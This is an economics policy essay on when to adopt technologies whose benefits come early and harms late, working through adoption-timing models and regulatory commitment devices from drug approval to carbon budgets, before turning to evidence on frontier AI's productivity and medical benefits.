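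Suppose the old technology in some sector produces 100 a year and grows by 2% a year, while the new one produces 120 and grows by 2.6%. The discount rate is 4%. There is a 10% probability that a disaster is coming and, if it is, a 5% chance each year that it strikes. The disaster would cause damage of 360 a year, and there is a 50% chance of getting stuck with the new technology. Switching gains 20 a year but carries an expected loss of 55, so the sector should wait. Once the probability of a disaster has fallen to 3%, the expected loss is 17 and the sector should switch.

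A private firm would switch too early if it bore only part of the damage. If it bore 120 of the 360, its own expected loss would be 12.5 a year and it would switch at once. A tax of about 43 a year on using the new technology would make it wait. But the right tax differs by sector, and a single rate cannot change the order in which sectors switch. If firms in the most dangerous sectors also bear the least damage, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring those sectors from using the technology until it has a longer record.

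### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

If the new technology in this example grew by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, the expected loss from switching today would rise from 55 to more than 310, while the immediate gain would still be 20. The loss rises because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows in step with the technology's capability, so a sector stuck with a faster-improving technology also suffers faster-growing damage. Faster growth also means that a short delay gives up a smaller share of the technology's total value, because more of that value lies in the distant future.

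Faster growth does have an opposite effect, since the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner. The following shares come from applying the formula to the paper's main example, in which damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output:

| Years without a disaster | Sectors that should have switched, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have switched, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
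| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The faster technology is slightly ahead after twenty years but then falls far behind. These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman set the probability of disaster at 20%, double the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, to allow for less severe misuses.

The result also depends on the kind of damage. In their online appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman show that faster growth calls for faster adoption if damage stays constant as the technology improves, or if it is smaller than the technology's output. Leaded gasoline was closer to constant damage, because the harm from a gallon depended on its lead content rather than on the quality of engines. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that growing damage fits AI better, since a model that writes more convincingly can also produce more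 convincing disinformation. That is plausible for deliberate misuse but less clear for accidents, because a more capable system may make fewer mistakes.

### What if people learn only by using it?

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about a new technology's danger at the same speed however many sectors use it. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can often recognise possible misuses before a technology is widespread. The assumption makes waiting look unusually good, because in their model a government that keeps everyone on the old technology still finds out whether the new one is dangerous.

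Joshua Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, which describes a two-period model where only use can reveal harm. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it, so full use reveals the truth for certain.

The calculations below use Gans's equations but not his numbers. Full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 3. The discount factor is 0.9, so anything in the second period counts for nine-tenths as much as it would in the first. The probability of harm is 40%.

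Full adoption in the first period is then worth 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, so a government that ignored learning would refuse. But if the harm shows promptly and the government can stop, the 60% chance that the technology proves safe and brings a further benefit of 1 adds 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The total is +0.34, so it is worth accepting an expected loss now to find out whether the technology is safe.

In general, with b for the benefit, d for the damage and δ for the discount factor, adoption is worthwhile in the reversible case if the probability of harm is below

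(1 + δ)b/(d + δb)

which is 49% here. Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the limit to 90%, but the algebra in the draft's own proof gives the plus sign. At a 90% probability of harm, full adoption would be worth about −1.6.

If adoption is irreversible, wider use in the first period makes the government more likely to discover a harm but leaves more of the economy stuck with it. At a 30% probability of harm, the best choice is to adopt in about 59% of the economy. This is worth 0.28, compared with 0.19 for adopting everywhere at once and 0.09 for starting only in the second period. (The draft's printed formula gives 77%, which again conflicts with the equation it is supposed to solve.) At a 35% probability, a government that could not learn would refuse to adopt, but one that learns from use should still adopt in about 46% of the economy. At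 40%, it should not adopt at all.

Gans's reply therefore weakens the case for waiting but does not eliminate it. When governments can learn about a technology only by using it and cannot reverse adoption, learning makes optimistic governments more cautious and moderately pessimistic ones more willing to adopt.

The historical cases contain both kinds of learning, so it is hard to say which assumption is more realistic. Chemists predicted the damage from CFCs before anyone saw it, but they started from measurements of CFCs that people had already released. Gans himself notes that laboratory tests work well for many physical products but less well when the effect depends on how people respond. For example, a classroom test of a chatbot may show whether it gives correct answers, but it can't show how education would change once every student has one.

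### Silence is evidence only after the latency has passed

Gans's argument for early adoption depends on the harm appearing while there is still time to act. If the harm in the example stays hidden through both periods, full adoption at a 40% probability of harm loses 0.2 in the first period and 0.18 in the second, for a total of −0.38. The case worth +0.34 has the same benefits and damage and differs only in how soon the harm is discovered. Full adoption breaks even only if a harmful technology has at least a 53% chance of causing visible harm in the first period.

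The ability to stop using a technology is also useless if its harm stays hidden, because nobody knows that they should stop. By contrast, with a 30% probability of harm that full use would reveal promptly, being able to stop raises the value of the best policy from 0.28 to 0.73. A government should then accept a loss of up to 0.45, nearly half of one period's benefit, to have that ability.

The effect of silence on a reasonable person's fear follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. Let p be the initial probability that a technology is harmful and F the share of harmful technologies of this kind that would have shown visible damage by now. If no damage has appeared, the probability of harm is

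p(1 − F)/(1 − pF)

Suppose a technology has a 40% probability of being harmful, and F is the chance that any harm would have appeared by now. If none has appeared, the probability falls to 39% if F is 5%, to 25% if F is 50%, and to 3% if F is 95%. F was close to zero for the slow damage that Henderson feared, so the 27 months without visible lead poisoning that impressed the 1925 conference were little evidence against it.

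Acemoglu and Lensman's model is open to the same objection. In the model, each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability of one, because a disaster that is coming could strike in any year. But if the harm cannot appear before year 30, the first 29 years provide no evidence, and the probability of disaster should still be 20% at the end of them. At the lower growth rate, a government that followed the adoption path in the table would by then have let the technology into more than a quarter of the economy without any new evidence that it was safe.

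A government does not always have to wait out the full latency, because it can look for a sign that appears before the damage. Lead in children's blood, for example, is measurable years before anyone could notice its effect on their schooling. An early measurement like this raises F without exposing anyone for longer, so it can inform the decision more than many additional users would. But somebody has to know what to measure, and at first nobody knew this for CFCs.

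### Trying the technology on a small scale

A pilot project is a compromise between waiting and adopting. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a newspaper-style commentary by Gans, recommended small experiments in place of a pause in AI development. In the first two-period example, where everyone learns the truth even without a pilot, an irreversible pilot covering a tenth of the economy would be worth 7.25, slightly less than waiting. If nobody could learn without the pilot, and the pilot revealed the whole truth, it would still be worth 7.25, but waiting would be worth nothing.

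Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, reaches a similar conclusion for companies deciding whether to install AI systems. A pilot is better than waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. When AI is improving quickly and an installed system is hard to upgrade, a company may do best to start a pilot now and postpone full installation. Tewari works for a venture capital firm, and the model covers a company's profits but not harm to outsiders. Still, it separates the decision about when to start learning from the decision about when to commit, which arguments about "slowing down" often combine.

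In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether a new AI system can go straight to the public or must go through a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator either allows general release or withdraws the system. They find that this works better than a tax on expected harm, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each of them expects.

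A small trial is a poor way to find some late harms, however long it runs. If damage begins only when a pollutant passes a threshold, or when a whole society has changed its habits, a trial on a thousand people will make the technology look safe when it isn't. A trial is more informative about harms that affect each user separately, such as a drug's side effects, if it runs long enough for them to appear.

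### The case for hard quotas

The discussion so far has assumed that the regulator knows as much as the developer. In practice, a developer usually knows more about its technology and may be more willing to put other people at risk. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) ask what a regulator should do when it doesn't know what the developer will learn or how much risk the developer will accept. They propose a hard quota, which lets the developer proceed untaxed up to a fixed level of development or deployment and then requires it to stop. The regulator adjusts the quota as it learns more.

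Koh and Sanguanmoo worry mainly about a pattern they call weak optimism. Suppose a company will continue as long as it thinks the chance of disaster is below 20%, while the regulator would stop at anything above 5%. No disaster happens, and this evidence lowers the company's private estimate from 19% to 15% and then to 10%. The company continues throughout, but a regulator with the same evidence would have stopped it at every point because the estimate never falls to 5%. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a robust rule, this kind of learning can leave society worse off than no learning.

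A tax is a weaker defence than the quota because the company can pay it and continue. To set the right tax, the regulator would also have to know the company's estimate and its willingness to take risks, whereas the quota stops the company whatever it believes. Below the quota, Koh and Sanguanmoo want no tax, so that the company remains free to respond to bad news. If a company that is less cautious than the regulator decides to stop, the regulator would have wanted to stop too.

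They also find that the regulator would never want to abandon the quota later. It would be tempted to loosen other equally robust rules to persuade a cautious company to continue. Under the quota, the regulator can infer that a company that has stopped has already gone further than the regulator would like. This seems to solve the problem of time inconsistency, but only for a regulator whose priorities stay the same. Their model doesn't include politicians who give extra weight to costs in the current term.

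The quota's strict limit is both its strength and its drawback, because it holds back a safe technology as much as a dangerous one until the regulator learns enough to raise the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo choose the rule that does best in the worst case, but they concede that this approach is not always a good guide to policy. It makes most sense when the worst case is very bad and the regulator knows little. A quota also requires a quantity that officials can measure. Governments could count kilograms of CFCs, but it is harder to find a number that tracks how dangerous an AI system is.

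### What delay costs

The simplest argument against waiting is that people lose the benefits. How much they lose depends on the best alternative available in the meantime. American drivers could have managed without leaded gasoline for ten years after 1925. But without penicillin for the ten years after the Second World War, many patients would have died of infections that nothing else could cure.

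Delay can also reduce learning. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, warn that overly strong regulation discourages experiments, and that markets usually provide too little innovation even without it. Losing those experiments matters if people learn from using the technology, but it matters less when the experiments are too short to reveal the harm in question.

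In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) weighs the deaths that would occur during a delay against the risk of launching AI far more capable than any human. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that such an AI could cure ageing. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once would therefore increase their average remaining life, compared with never launching, even if the launch had a 97% chance of killing everyone, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

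The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, so it is no reason to launch now if waiting would make the launch safer. To see how timing changes the answer, suppose that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and that 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting. Bostrom's assumptions about lifespan then give these averages:

| Risk if launched now | Years of life from launching now | Years of life from waiting one year |
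|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,330 | 1,305 |
| 20% | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| 50% | 700 | 752 |

If the risk started at 50%, it would be worth waiting roughly nine years for it to fall to about 20%. Bostrom's own models also tend to give delays of a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. The best wait is short when research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, and also when it is very slow, because waiting then does little to reduce the risk.

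In many cases, he prefers to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can examine the actual system. Where tests are available, the launch should come early if the system keeps passing and be delayed longer if it keeps failing. This is quasi-option value again, but here each year of waiting has a large downside.

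The conclusion depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people who are already alive, though he told critics in an online discussion of the paper that he would not claim this was the correct view. If future generations count too, extinction is a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now living, and he notes that his earlier work found that even very long delays could then be justified. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people should accept more. Bostrom's simplest model also treats 1,400 more years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot, and when he allows for this reluctance, the best delays become longer.

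The catastrophe in these models happens at launch, so the models are of little use for assessing an AI system that seems to work well for years while doing unnoticed damage. A pause of a few months before deployment would help with that danger only if researchers had a test that could detect it early.

Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause can be worse than none. If it comes too early and nothing seems to happen, people may refuse to pause again when a pause would help more. Development may move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Computer chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A government comparing waiting with adoption should therefore base the comparison on a delay it could enforce, and ask what researchers would learn during that time.

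## Which commitment devices have held up over decades?

A plan to wait, or to adopt a technology and stop if it proves harmful, is useful only if a later government carries it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) makes the best-known argument that governments should bind themselves. One of its examples is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. Suppose that living there is worth 30 to the residents, floods would do 80 of damage to unprotected houses, and levees would cost the public 50. If people believed that the government would never build levees, they would stay away. But once the houses exist, it makes sense to spend 50 to prevent 80 of damage, and everyone can predict that the government will do so. So people build, and the public spends 50 on levees for a benefit of 30.

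The government in this example makes the best decision available at each point. It still ends up with a bad result because other people anticipate what it will do, not because it is short-sighted. Late harms can create the same problem. If a company expects the government to relent once millions of people depend on its product, the company has a reason to reach that many people quickly.

Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that were simple enough that everyone would notice when an official broke them, and slow to change except in emergencies. For example, they suggested that new tax and monetary rules take effect only two years after Congress passes them.

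Officials with discretion cannot make anyone believe that they will refuse to build levees on a flood plain, but a binding rule can. This answers an old objection among economists, described by Stanley Fischer in 1988, that officials with discretion could always adopt whatever a good rule would require. Another objection still holds, which is that binding the future also binds it to mistakes. A rule that gains 20 when it is right and loses 100 when it is wrong is worth having only if the chance of a mistake is below one in six.

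The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that a rule can reduce this danger by prescribing different responses to different circumstances. But nobody can list every circumstance in advance. The Montreal Protocol instead let a large majority of its members change the required cuts as evidence came in. Most other devices are less flexible or easier to escape, and some have stayed in force for decades while achieving little.

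### Selling the drug first and confirming the benefit later

Since 1992 the FDA has granted "accelerated approval" to some drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that probably predicts a benefit to patients. The company can start selling the drug but has to run and pay for a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails. The experts who cleared leaded gasoline in 1926 also wanted research to continue after sales resumed, but nobody had a duty to pay for it.

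The confirmatory trials often run late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a review by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers 278 approvals granted by the end of 2021. Trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original deadline. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials. Some delays are unavoidable, but a company has little reason to hurry when it earns money from the drug during the trial and may lose the drug's approval afterwards.

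For cancer drugs, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 uses approved from 2013 to 2017:

| Outcome | Uses |
|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years | 7 |

Confirmatory trials showed that 20 of the 46 helped patients live longer or improved their quality of life. At least nine of the 29 conversions therefore lacked such evidence. The FDA often accepts a second surrogate instead, most commonly the time before the cancer grows or the patient dies. One conversion in a wider group of 48 followed a negative trial. Cliff warned in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that the agency gives up much of its leverage when it converts an approval, because withdrawing the drug then becomes harder.

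These drugs may still work despite the missing evidence. In some trials, patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, which can hide a gain in survival. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that early access gave Medicare patients about 76,000 extra years of life between 2012 and 2022, at an added cost of $20.1 billion. Three approvals produced 68% of the gain, while 17% of the patients took drugs for uses that were later withdrawn. A few very effective drugs can justify approving many that fail, but the net benefit shrinks the longer the failed drugs stay on sale.

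### Twelve years to remove Makena

Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, shows how long it can take to withdraw a drug when the company resists. Witten (2023) gives the sequence in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*. The FDA approved Makena in February 2011 because it had reduced early births in one trial. The confirmatory trial, with nearly four times as many women, found no significant effect on early births or on the babies' health. In October 2020, the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena.

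The manufacturer asked for a hearing nine days later. The FDA took ten months to grant the request and held the hearing in October 2022. By then the company agreed that the trial had not confirmed a benefit to babies, and the advisers voted 15–0 that it had not. The company argued that the trial had enrolled too many women at low risk, but the FDA's staff had looked for a benefit among higher-risk women and found none. Fortune (2023) reported that the FDA ordered Makena off the market on 6 April 2023. That was twelve years after the approval and 30 months after the proposal to withdraw it, and the drug could stay on sale throughout the dispute.

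In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants a drug accelerated approval. In January 2025 the agency announced that it generally intends to do so, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025). The timing matters because patients are less willing to join a trial, in which they may not receive the drug, once their own doctor can prescribe it. The FDA had already rejected a Regeneron cancer drug in March 2024 over enrolment in the drug's trials, as BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?* recounts.

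The reform also sped up withdrawals. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) report in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* that only three companies have contested a withdrawal. The dispute over Avastin for breast cancer took 11 months and the one over Makena took 30, but the FDA used its new powers to remove the myeloma drug Pepaxto in seven. One case is not much evidence. The rise in withdrawals, from six cancer uses between 1999 and 2021 to 25 since then, is more encouraging, although it began before the reform.

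Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. This drop is less impressive than it looks because the study ended in 2023, so it could not have included a drug approved in 2017 that took ten years to leave the market.

The FDA can still make exceptions. In September 2025 it approved a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that affects fewer than 150 Americans, although the confirmatory trial had not started enrolling. The company had planned to pay for the trial by selling a voucher that came with the approval. Some confirmatory trials are also still overdue. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 American cancer approvals still awaiting confirmation had missed their deadlines.

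Pressure to keep a doubtful drug on the market comes from patients as well as companies. In 2025, after several patients treated with the gene therapy Elevidys had died, the FDA demanded that the manufacturer stop shipping it. Parents of children with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, campaigned to restore access, and the agency relented for patients who could still walk.

### Mining companies that vouched for themselves

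Financial assurance deals with the judgment-proof problem, in which a company has no money left to pay for the harm it caused. Since 1977, American coal operators have had to post a bond before they start mining, to cover the cost of restoring the land. If the operator fails to do the work, the regulator can use the bond to pay someone else to do it. The bond works even if the company has disappeared, provided it is large enough and someone other than the company backs it.

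Federal law lets states drop the second condition. Under "self-bonding", a company guarantees the clean-up based on its own finances. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by Congress's auditors, notes that three of the largest American coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. One of them, Alpha Natural Resources, had about $676 million of self-bonded clean-up costs, according to Insurance Journal's *Alpha Natural Resources Reaches Deal with U.S. to Exit Bankruptcy, Clean-Up Mines* (2016).

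Wyoming asked Alpha for a proper bond earlier in 2015, but the company had not supplied one when it filed for bankruptcy that August. Wyoming Public Media's *WY & Alpha Reach Agreement On Clean-Up Debt* (2015) reported that the state estimated the clean-up there at up to $411 million and that its first agreement with the company covered $61 million. Self-bonding makes such a shortfall hard to avoid, because the regulator finds out that the guarantee is unsound when the company can least afford to replace it, and insisting on a replacement may bankrupt the company.

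A 2016 settlement required Alpha to replace its self-bonds with acceptable ones, according to Wyoming Public Media (2016), so the public did not simply lose the money. Alpha's lenders wanted to take over its best mines, which probably helped.

Self-bonding then declined. Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* put the national total at $3.86 billion during the bankruptcies. By 2017, self-bonds made up about $1.2 billion of the $10.2 billion in guarantees of all kinds, according to the energy research group IEEFA. GAO had found that coal was the only energy or mining industry it had reviewed in which companies could guarantee their own obligations. In 2018 it recommended that Congress end the practice, but Congress had not done so by February 2026. Specialist insurers called surety companies now back most of the guarantees, which is safer, although a slump in coal could hurt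 many of their customers at once.

The Canadian province of Alberta has a weaker system for its oil sands and coal mines. It lets companies count the value of their mines as security, so an oil sands operator may owe little until its reserves run low. *The 2025 Mine Financial Security Program Update* (Yewchuk and Olszynski, 2025) reported that in September 2025 the province held C$2.6 billion in security against an estimated clean-up cost of C$52.7 billion, or about 5%.

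When a mine has 15 years of reserves left, its owner has to start depositing 10% of the clean-up cost each year. One Syncrude oil sands mine reached that point in 2025, and the company paid C$869 million, the first security collected from an oil sands operator in ten years. The schedule would work if mines closed only when they ran out of oil. But if oil prices collapse, a mine could close with decades of reserves in the ground and almost no money set aside, and the reserves that served as security would be worth little. Yewchuk and Olszynski expect no such deposits for five of the seven oil sands mines until at least 2037.

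### Funds for dismantling nuclear power stations

Nuclear operators have generally set aside much more. American operators pay into trust funds that they cannot spend on anything else, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission checks the balances at least every two years.

Suppose dismantling a reactor will cost $1 billion in 40 years, and its fund earns 2% a year above inflation. The operator has to pay in about $16.6 million a year. If the reactor closes after 25 years, the fund will hold only $530 million and will need another 32 years of growth to reach the full sum. American rules allow up to 60 years for dismantling a closed reactor, which often gives the fund enough time, but the site stays unusable for longer.

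The cost estimate is a weak point. In 2012 congressional auditors compared the commission's formula with detailed estimates for twelve reactors, and for five of them the formula gave only 57–76% of the expected cost. Investment losses can also cause shortfalls. After the 2008 crash the commission found shortfalls at more than twenty reactors, though most of these shortfalls disappeared as markets recovered and owners added money or guarantees.

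In Britain, the estimated cost of dismantling the power stations that EDF now runs nearly doubled in real terms between 2004 and 2021, to £23.5 billion. The government added £10.7 billion to the fund for dismantling them in two years. Much of the fund had been held in a government account that earned very little.

German utilities used to keep their provisions for nuclear waste on their own balance sheets, so the money depended on the companies staying solvent. As their profits fell, the government made them transfer about €24 billion to a public fund in 2017. This protected the public if a utility went bankrupt, but the state took on the risk that storing the waste would cost more than expected, in return for a surcharge of about 35% included in the sum. The utilities still have to pay for dismantling the reactors.

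### Approvals that expire

An expiry date on a product's approval makes the company justify keeping it on sale, whereas a bond pays for damage but leaves the product on the market. The European Union normally approves a pesticide's active ingredient for up to ten years at first and up to fifteen years at each renewal. It approves genetically modified crops sold as food or feed for ten years at a time.

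The best evidence that regulators can make companies justify keeping old products on sale comes from an EU review of pesticides. When it began in the early 1990s, about 1,000 active ingredients were on the market. By 2009, about 250 had passed and some 70 had failed. Most of the rest, about two-thirds of the original total, were gone because companies had withdrawn them or not submitted complete evidence. Many were probably obsolete products with small sales, so the number removed doesn't measure how much harm the review prevented. But the EU did not have to prove that each ingredient was harmful to remove it, whereas the American chemicals law of 1976 left 62,000 substances on sale unless the EPA acted.

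Expiry dates are weaker when the regulator runs late. EU law lets the Commission extend a pesticide's approval until it reaches a decision, provided the delay is not the applicant's fault. The weedkiller glyphosate received a ten-year approval in July 2002, but the Commission extended it repeatedly and did not renew it until December 2017. That five-year renewal lasted six years because the next review was also late. In 2023 member states failed to reach the required majority either for or against glyphosate, and the Commission renewed it for ten years.

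The authorisation of a modified crop continues automatically if its owner applied for renewal in time. MON 810, a maize authorised in 1998, came up for renewal in 2007. Spanish farmers were still growing it in 2024, although no final decision had been made on renewing its authorisation for cultivation.

These extensions are hard to avoid entirely. The EU has some 400 approved pesticide ingredients, each due for renewal every ten to fifteen years, so reviewers would have to finish about 27 to 40 a year. Letting approvals lapse whenever reviewers fell behind would hurt companies and farmers because of a staff shortage. But when extensions are automatic, a company benefits from a slow review. In February 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission may not extend approvals routinely and must examine whether the applicant contributed to the delay. That December the Commission proposed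 open-ended approvals for most pesticide ingredients, partly to free reviewers for newer products.

### Britain's carbon budgets

The UK Climate Change Act of 2008 ties a distant target to a series of nearer ones. Only a handful of members of Parliament voted against it. The original target was to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 80% from their 1990 level by 2050. In 2019 Parliament changed this to net zero, which means that removals must balance any remaining emissions. The government sets five-year limits, called carbon budgets, about twelve years ahead. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends each limit and reports on progress every year. If the government sets a different limit, it has to explain why.

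Setting limits so early gives businesses time to plan, but it also lets politicians make promises that their successors will have to keep. The arrangement had its first serious test in 2011, when the finance minister, George Osborne, feared that the fourth budget would hurt industry and secured a review of it for 2014. Under the act, a government can change a budget only if the circumstances behind it have changed significantly. The committee advised that they had not, and the government kept the budget unchanged.

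Britain met its first three budgets, which ran from 2008 to 2022, with some help from a recession and the pandemic. By 2024 its emissions were about half their 1990 level, largely because power stations had stopped burning coal. A carbon tax on electricity generation and subsidies for wind power contributed directly to that change, so it is hard to tell how much the act added.

The British government is not fined for missing a carbon budget, but ministers have to tell Parliament how they will make up for the excess emissions, and campaigners can go to court if the plans are inadequate. The High Court ruled against the government's plans in 2022 and again in 2024, and ministers had to write new ones, but the court cannot carry out the plans itself. Governments can also keep the target and weaken the policies meant to meet it. In 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak postponed a ban on new petrol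 and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035 while promising that Britain would still reach net zero. The next government restored the 2030 date.

The agreement between the main parties has since broken down. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act, and Reform UK, which was then leading national polls, also wanted to abandon net zero. As of 2026, the governing Labour Party supports the act, so the act's future depends largely on the next general election, due by August 2029. Parliament could repeal it by a simple majority.

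### The repeal of the American endangerment finding

The United States had a climate commitment that was easier to undo. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must limit emissions from new vehicles if its head judges that they contribute to pollution that endangers public health or welfare. In 1977, after the court battle over leaded gasoline, Congress changed the test from pollution that "will endanger" health to pollution that could reasonably be expected to endanger it. In December 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases met this test. This endangerment finding required the agency to regulate them.

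A federal appeals court upheld the finding in 2012, and it survived the first Trump administration. The second Trump administration proposed repealing it in July 2025 and repealed it in February 2026, along with the greenhouse gas limits for cars and trucks. The EPA relied mainly on the legal argument that this part of the Clean Air Act does not cover global climate change, so it did not have to show that the gases were harmless. States and environmental groups challenged the repeal in court. If the courts accept the EPA's reading, a future administration may be unable to restore the finding without Congress.

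The endangerment finding lasted sixteen years, but its repeal took less than seven months from proposal to final rule and did not require a vote in Congress. Tesla, which sold emission credits to other carmakers, asked the EPA to keep the finding, but many businesses stood to gain from looser limits.

### What happens if nobody acts

These cases suggest that a device is strongest when the protection stays in place if nobody acts. A coal bond held by a third party remains available if the regulator is distracted, while a drug with a failed trial remains on sale until the FDA removes it. But this protects only against neglect. The endangerment finding would have stayed in force by default, but an administration set out to repeal it and succeeded. To survive a determined opponent, a commitment also needs a difficult repeal procedure or powerful groups that would lose from its repeal, as the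 makers of substitutes would have if governments had abandoned the ozone treaty.

| Device | Who must act to make it work | What happens if nobody acts | How people evaded or weakened it | Who gained from keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated drug approval | The company has to finish the trial, and the FDA has to remove a drug that fails | The drug stays on sale | Late trials, second surrogates and long appeals | Patients and companies gained from early sales, and insurers from withdrawals |
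| Coal bonds backed by a third party | The regulator has to demand a large enough bond before mining starts | The guarantee remains available | Low cost estimates, or self-bonds in place of real ones | Taxpayers, nearby residents and surety companies |
| Alberta's mine security | The regulator has to collect money while the mine is still valuable | The public carries most of the risk | Companies counted future production as security | Mining companies |
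| Nuclear dismantling funds | The operator has to pay in, and the regulator has to update the estimate | Money already paid stays in the fund, but a shortfall can grow | Low cost estimates and, in Germany, provisions on company balance sheets | Taxpayers and communities near the plants |
| EU expiry dates | The company has to apply, and the regulator has to finish its review | Approval ends if the company does not apply, but usually continues if the review is late | Repeated extensions | Makers of newer alternatives |
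| UK carbon budgets | Ministers have to adopt policies that meet the budgets | The limits remain law, but emissions may exceed them | Inadequate plans and postponed policies | Clean-energy investors and environmental groups |
| US endangerment finding | The EPA has to set limits and enforce them | The finding and existing limits stay in force | A new administration repealed it | Makers of electric cars and people exposed to climate damage |

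## Does frontier AI have early benefits and late harms?

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, only partly fits the pattern. Many of its benefits have arrived, and some of the harms that researchers fear most would build up slowly. But other harms were visible early, and some of the largest benefits may be decades away. There is much better evidence for the early effects than for the late ones, but that would be true whether or not the late harms are real.

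### Benefits that people can already measure

The clearest gains are in individual tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the usual productivity gain at 20–60% in controlled studies and 15–30% in most workplace experiments.

Whole companies have gained far less. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026), over 80% of firms surveyed reported that AI had no effect on their productivity or employment in the previous three years. Executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Executives in an American survey were more positive, reporting an average gain of 1.8% in 2025 and expecting 3.0% in 2026, according to that study's *AI Survey Appendix*. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards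 et al., 2026) describes adoption at most of these firms as widespread but shallow. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards et al., 2026) adds that measured gains lag behind the gains executives perceive.

AI can make workers much faster at some tasks while raising their firm's productivity only a little. If AI makes people 25% faster at tasks that fill a tenth of their day, the day's work takes 98% as long as before, so productivity rises by about 2%.

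Some of the best evidence of a benefit comes from breast screening. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published its final results in January. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, brings together the trial's main figures:

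| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women screened | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the result makes a large increase unlikely. The trial did not measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have made the women ill. The early benefit is therefore shown only by a surrogate measure, like those the FDA accepts for some cancer drugs.

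A capable model does not necessarily benefit its users. In a trial that Sánchez describes, doctors scored 76% on written cases with GPT-4, an older model, and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

The most discussed evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The centres used AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The fall remained after the researchers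 adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

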